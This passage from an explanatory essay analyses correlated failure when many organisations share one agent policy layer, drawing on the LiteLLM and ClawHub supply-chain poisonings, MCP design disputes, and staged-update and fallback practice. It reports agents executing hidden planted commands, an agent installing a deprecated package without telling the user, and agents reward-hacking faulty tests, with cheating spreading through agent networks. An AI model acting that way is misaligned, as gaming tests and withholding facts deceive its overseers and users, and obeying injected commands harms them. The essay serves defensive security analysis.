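| Chance that all 100 fail together (β × p) | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The common layer halves the number of failures and makes a year without failures much more likely. But all 100 organisations fail together about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000. Separate layers sometimes fail together too, because their owners may rent from the same cloud company or use the same free software packages.

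Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much worse it is to fail together. Let L be the cost of a joint failure, measured in single failures. The expected yearly costs are:

Separate layers: 0.9 + 0.001 × L

Common layer: 0.1 + 0.004 × L

The common layer does less harm if L is below about 267. If 100 offices can't email their sales reports for a morning, the total harm is probably about 100 times the harm to one office, so the common layer is clearly better. If 100 hospitals lose agents that they rely on, L could be far above 267, because no neighbouring hospital could take over the work and the same few engineers would have to help all of them.

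An individual organisation has little reason to make this comparison. Its own risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, while others, such as the hospitals' patients, bear much of the extra harm when organisations fail together. Buyers might therefore adopt a common layer even where it makes society worse off. Regulators in health care or payments would have a reason to look at the joint risk, which no single buyer would include in its own assessment.

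The model also treats p as fixed, but p could rise as more organisations adopt a common layer, because a flaw in that layer is worth more to an attacker. With β at 0.8, p would have to fall to 0.125%, an eighth of its value for separate layers, to bring the chance of a joint failure back to 0.1%.

### The case against a monoculture, and the reply

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows. It warned that critical infrastructure depended so heavily on one vendor's operating system that a single blow could disrupt all of it, and concluded that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). The argument applies to any dominant operating system, even a well-made one. Gutmann, one of the co-authors, told the NZ Herald, "If everyone was using Linux we'd have the same problem."

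Uniformity can also do harm when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers who choose from the same pool of applicants, using either their own judgement or a more accurate common algorithm. Every employer may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet employers can make worse hires overall because they all follow one ranking and repeat its mistakes. The agent equivalent might be a shared reputation service that underrates a good document agent, causing the agent to lose work at every company instead of one.

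That result depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. Neither model covers outages or attacks, so Geer and colleagues' argument is more relevant to an autonomy layer.

The usual reply is that shared code gets more testing and maintenance, and that its maintainers can fix a flaw once for everyone. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. The study used a live agent to run 200 skills that scans had flagged, and the agent also read text with hidden instructions. It executed the planted command in 48.5% of cases. In almost all of them, the agent's own command line ran the command before the skill started, and only 5.0% involved a flaw in the skill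 itself. Changing how the harness passes information to skills could therefore prevent most of these attacks without waiting for thousands of skill authors to act.

Li and colleagues also found that sharing a flawed package is often less serious than it looks. Among the skills whose dependencies they could check, 49.6% used a package version with a known vulnerability. But input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

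Two failures in ordinary software show where the reply is weaker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but recovery took days because many of the computers could no longer start normally and someone had to repair each one by hand.

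Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free package that Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021. The maintainers quickly published a fix, found it incomplete, and released further versions the same month. But developers had built Log4j into so many other packages that companies often didn't know they were running it. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

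Even if maintainers write a fix only once, organisations have to install it in many places. Automatic updates would have helped with Log4Shell, but they also spread a faulty CrowdStrike update to millions of computers before anyone could stop it. A common autonomy layer would need a fast way to deliver fixes and some protection against faulty ones.

### The poisoned LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets a program call many vendors' models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool the developers used to scan their own code for security problems.

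Estimates of the package's downloads and time online differ. PyPI, the registry that distributed it, counted more than 119,000 downloads (*Incident Report*, 2026). PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That lower count is still about 1,000 downloads a minute, although automated systems probably account for many of them.

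Mercor, a start-up that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company described itself as one of thousands of firms affected by the attack. Although PyPI could stop new downloads within hours, victims still had to replace the keys that had already been stolen.

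LiteLLM's official packaged version specified exactly which release of each component to install, so customers running it avoided the malware. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations instead fetched the newest version. A common cause therefore need not hit all 100 deployments in the calculation, and how customers install updates affects how many it hits.

### A disputed design in MCP's development kits

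The official MCP development kits can start a program on the user's computer, and they leave developers to stop outsiders from influencing which program starts. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw. OX, which sells security software, ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products. Three had a patch when OX published its findings in spring 2026.

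OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Those totals overstate the danger, because a product is at risk only if outside input can reach the setting. But the kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all share the same design, so writing the software separately in four languages gave no protection.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design, saying that the behaviour was intended and that developers were responsible for checking the input. OX wanted the kits to accept only approved commands, which would have protected products built on them without redesigning each one. Anthropic's position is defensible, since the feature is meant to start local programs. Still, the dispute exposes a gap in the argument that shared code can be fixed once, because the people able to fix it must first agree that it needs fixing.

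Sometimes nobody maintains the shared code. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four serious flaws in example servers that their maintainers archived in May 2025. Glow counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages by developers and their agents since July 2025, though no one has yet seen an attack that uses the flaws.

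Glow examined sessions in which an agent installed or suggested one of these old servers. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data. This happened in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with models from three companies, so separate harnesses shared a weakness that came from what their models had learned. In one session, the agent read a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

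Default settings have caused trouble too. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, an IBM tool for building agents, which by default logged visitors in automatically and gave them full administrative access. IBM had shortened how long that access lasted but had not fixed the flaw. Its bulletin of 28 October 2026 covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Customers who had turned off automatic login would presumably have avoided the problem.

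### Poisoned skills

The largest documented poisoning of a skill registry hit ClawHub, where users of the OpenClaw assistant share skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February 2026, and one account had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a skill file and an account more than a week old.

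ClawHub responded by scanning every skill daily and blocking those it judged malicious, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the registry had removed or marked the early malicious skills, but the attackers' servers were still active and receiving new skills to distribute more than three months after researchers first exposed them.

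Other registries have the same problem. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in three that claimed to run security checks.

Scanning is hard partly because the registries grow so quickly. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Its three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. In a much smaller sample, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that human reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, so the scanners may do better at spotting plain malware.

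MCP servers have had similar problems. OX placed a harmless test entry in nine of 11 registries. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported on servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Their malware started before the agent made its first tool call, so a policy check that runs before each tool call would have come too late. A common layer would also have to control which servers a harness may install and start.

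### When agents learn from each other

Agents can also fail together through contagion, when a problem passes from one to the next. In a common-cause failure, such as a bad rule reaching 100 agents directly, correcting the rule may be enough. But if one agent picks up bad behaviour from another, the people responsible also have to find and cut the links between them.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that produced both kinds of failure. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that simply returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

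A single sentence led many agents to cheat without any of them having to learn it from another. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Only four cheated among 68 agents that worked in teams, had no earlier work to look at and did not receive the sentence. A vendor that put a similar sentence in every agent's standing instructions could cause the same problem everywhere at once.

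To study contagion, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

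In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated too. A common record of agents' work could spread bad behaviour in this way, even if the policy engine refused every bad action. Agents probably shouldn't see the details of refused actions, although auditors need them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

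The two kinds of failure can also combine. All 256 agents in each network ran the same model, so they shared a tendency to copy. In a separate experiment with several models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Using several models might therefore slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that all of one vendor's models will resist copying.

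These results come from programming problems with a built-in fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. No one knows how often this happens at companies that use teams of agents.

### Several implementations and common tests

Independent implementations of one specification limit the damage from a bug or a poisoned release. Suppose 50 of the 100 deployments use one policy engine and 50 use another, and each engine has a 0.4% yearly chance of a fault that stops all its users. The expected number of deployments that fail is 0.4 a year, the same as if all 100 used one engine. But the chance that all 100 fail in the same year falls from 0.4% to 0.0016% (0.004²), if the faults are independent. The chance that at least one engine fails roughly doubles, to 0.8%.

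It is hard to make two engines independent. They may use the same free package, and both will reproduce an error in the specification, as the MCP kits did. A second engine also needs its own maintainers, and if it gets little testing, its higher failure rate could cancel the benefit. For a small market, one well-maintained engine may be better, with a second reserved for hospitals, banks and others for whom a joint failure would be very harmful.

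Conformance tests check whether different products give the same verdict in the same situation. They are good at finding a product that ignores blind-copied recipients when the specification says to check them. They can't find a problem that the specification doesn't cover, because the tests usually come from the same document. The tests should also cover failure. For example, a tester can switch off the policy service while an agent is trying to send an email and see whether the email goes out.

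### Slower updates with an exception for urgent fixes

A staged update goes to a few customers first. If a vendor sends a new policy engine to one of the 100 deployments and waits a day before sending it to ten and later to the rest, a fault that appears within that day affects only one organisation. New rules should be staged like new code, because one bad rule can stop as many agents as a bad program.

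Customers can add their own delay. PyPI recommends refusing packages until they are, for example, three days old. That would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which the registry blocked within three hours. But a delay leaves customers exposed when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so PyPI advises pairing it with a system that lets security updates through. Users also help detect malware, and they filed 13 reports about the LiteLLM versions. If everyone waited three days, detection would depend much more on researchers who scan new packages.

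A tool's contents can change even when its version number is fixed. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers with a fixed version still fetched new dependencies without notice. A company needs to record the exact version and fingerprint of every component, including those that other components bring in.

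### Keeping agents working during an outage

A local fallback lets an agent keep following the rules when a shared service fails. The company stores a recent copy of its policies next to the harness, along with a small engine that can apply them. The email assistant can then keep blocking messages to outsiders during an outage. This also lowers L, because a failed service no longer stops every customer's work.

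The local copy can become outdated. If the company revokes the document agent's access during the outage, the copy won't show the change. It should therefore expire, and sooner for riskier actions. The assistant might be allowed to use stored rules for a day to search files but for only an hour to send mail. The fallback also has to work without the failed service. A local engine that needs to sign in to the same operator would stop working too.

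When neither the service nor a valid copy is available, an action should wait if the expected harm of taking it unchecked is greater than the cost of delay:

P(harm without the check) × cost of the harm > cost of waiting

Suppose one in 1,000 unchecked emails to outsiders would leak a confidential file, and a leak costs $50,000 on average. Sending an email unchecked then costs $50 on average, so the assistant should hold it for a check unless the delay would cost more than that.

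Some agents can cause damage by stopping. An agent that controls the cooling in a data centre, for example, needs a safe reduced mode, such as holding the last approved temperature until an engineer takes over. The company should choose and rehearse these responses for each kind of action before an outage, because the outage may also disable the agents the company would normally use to fix the problem.
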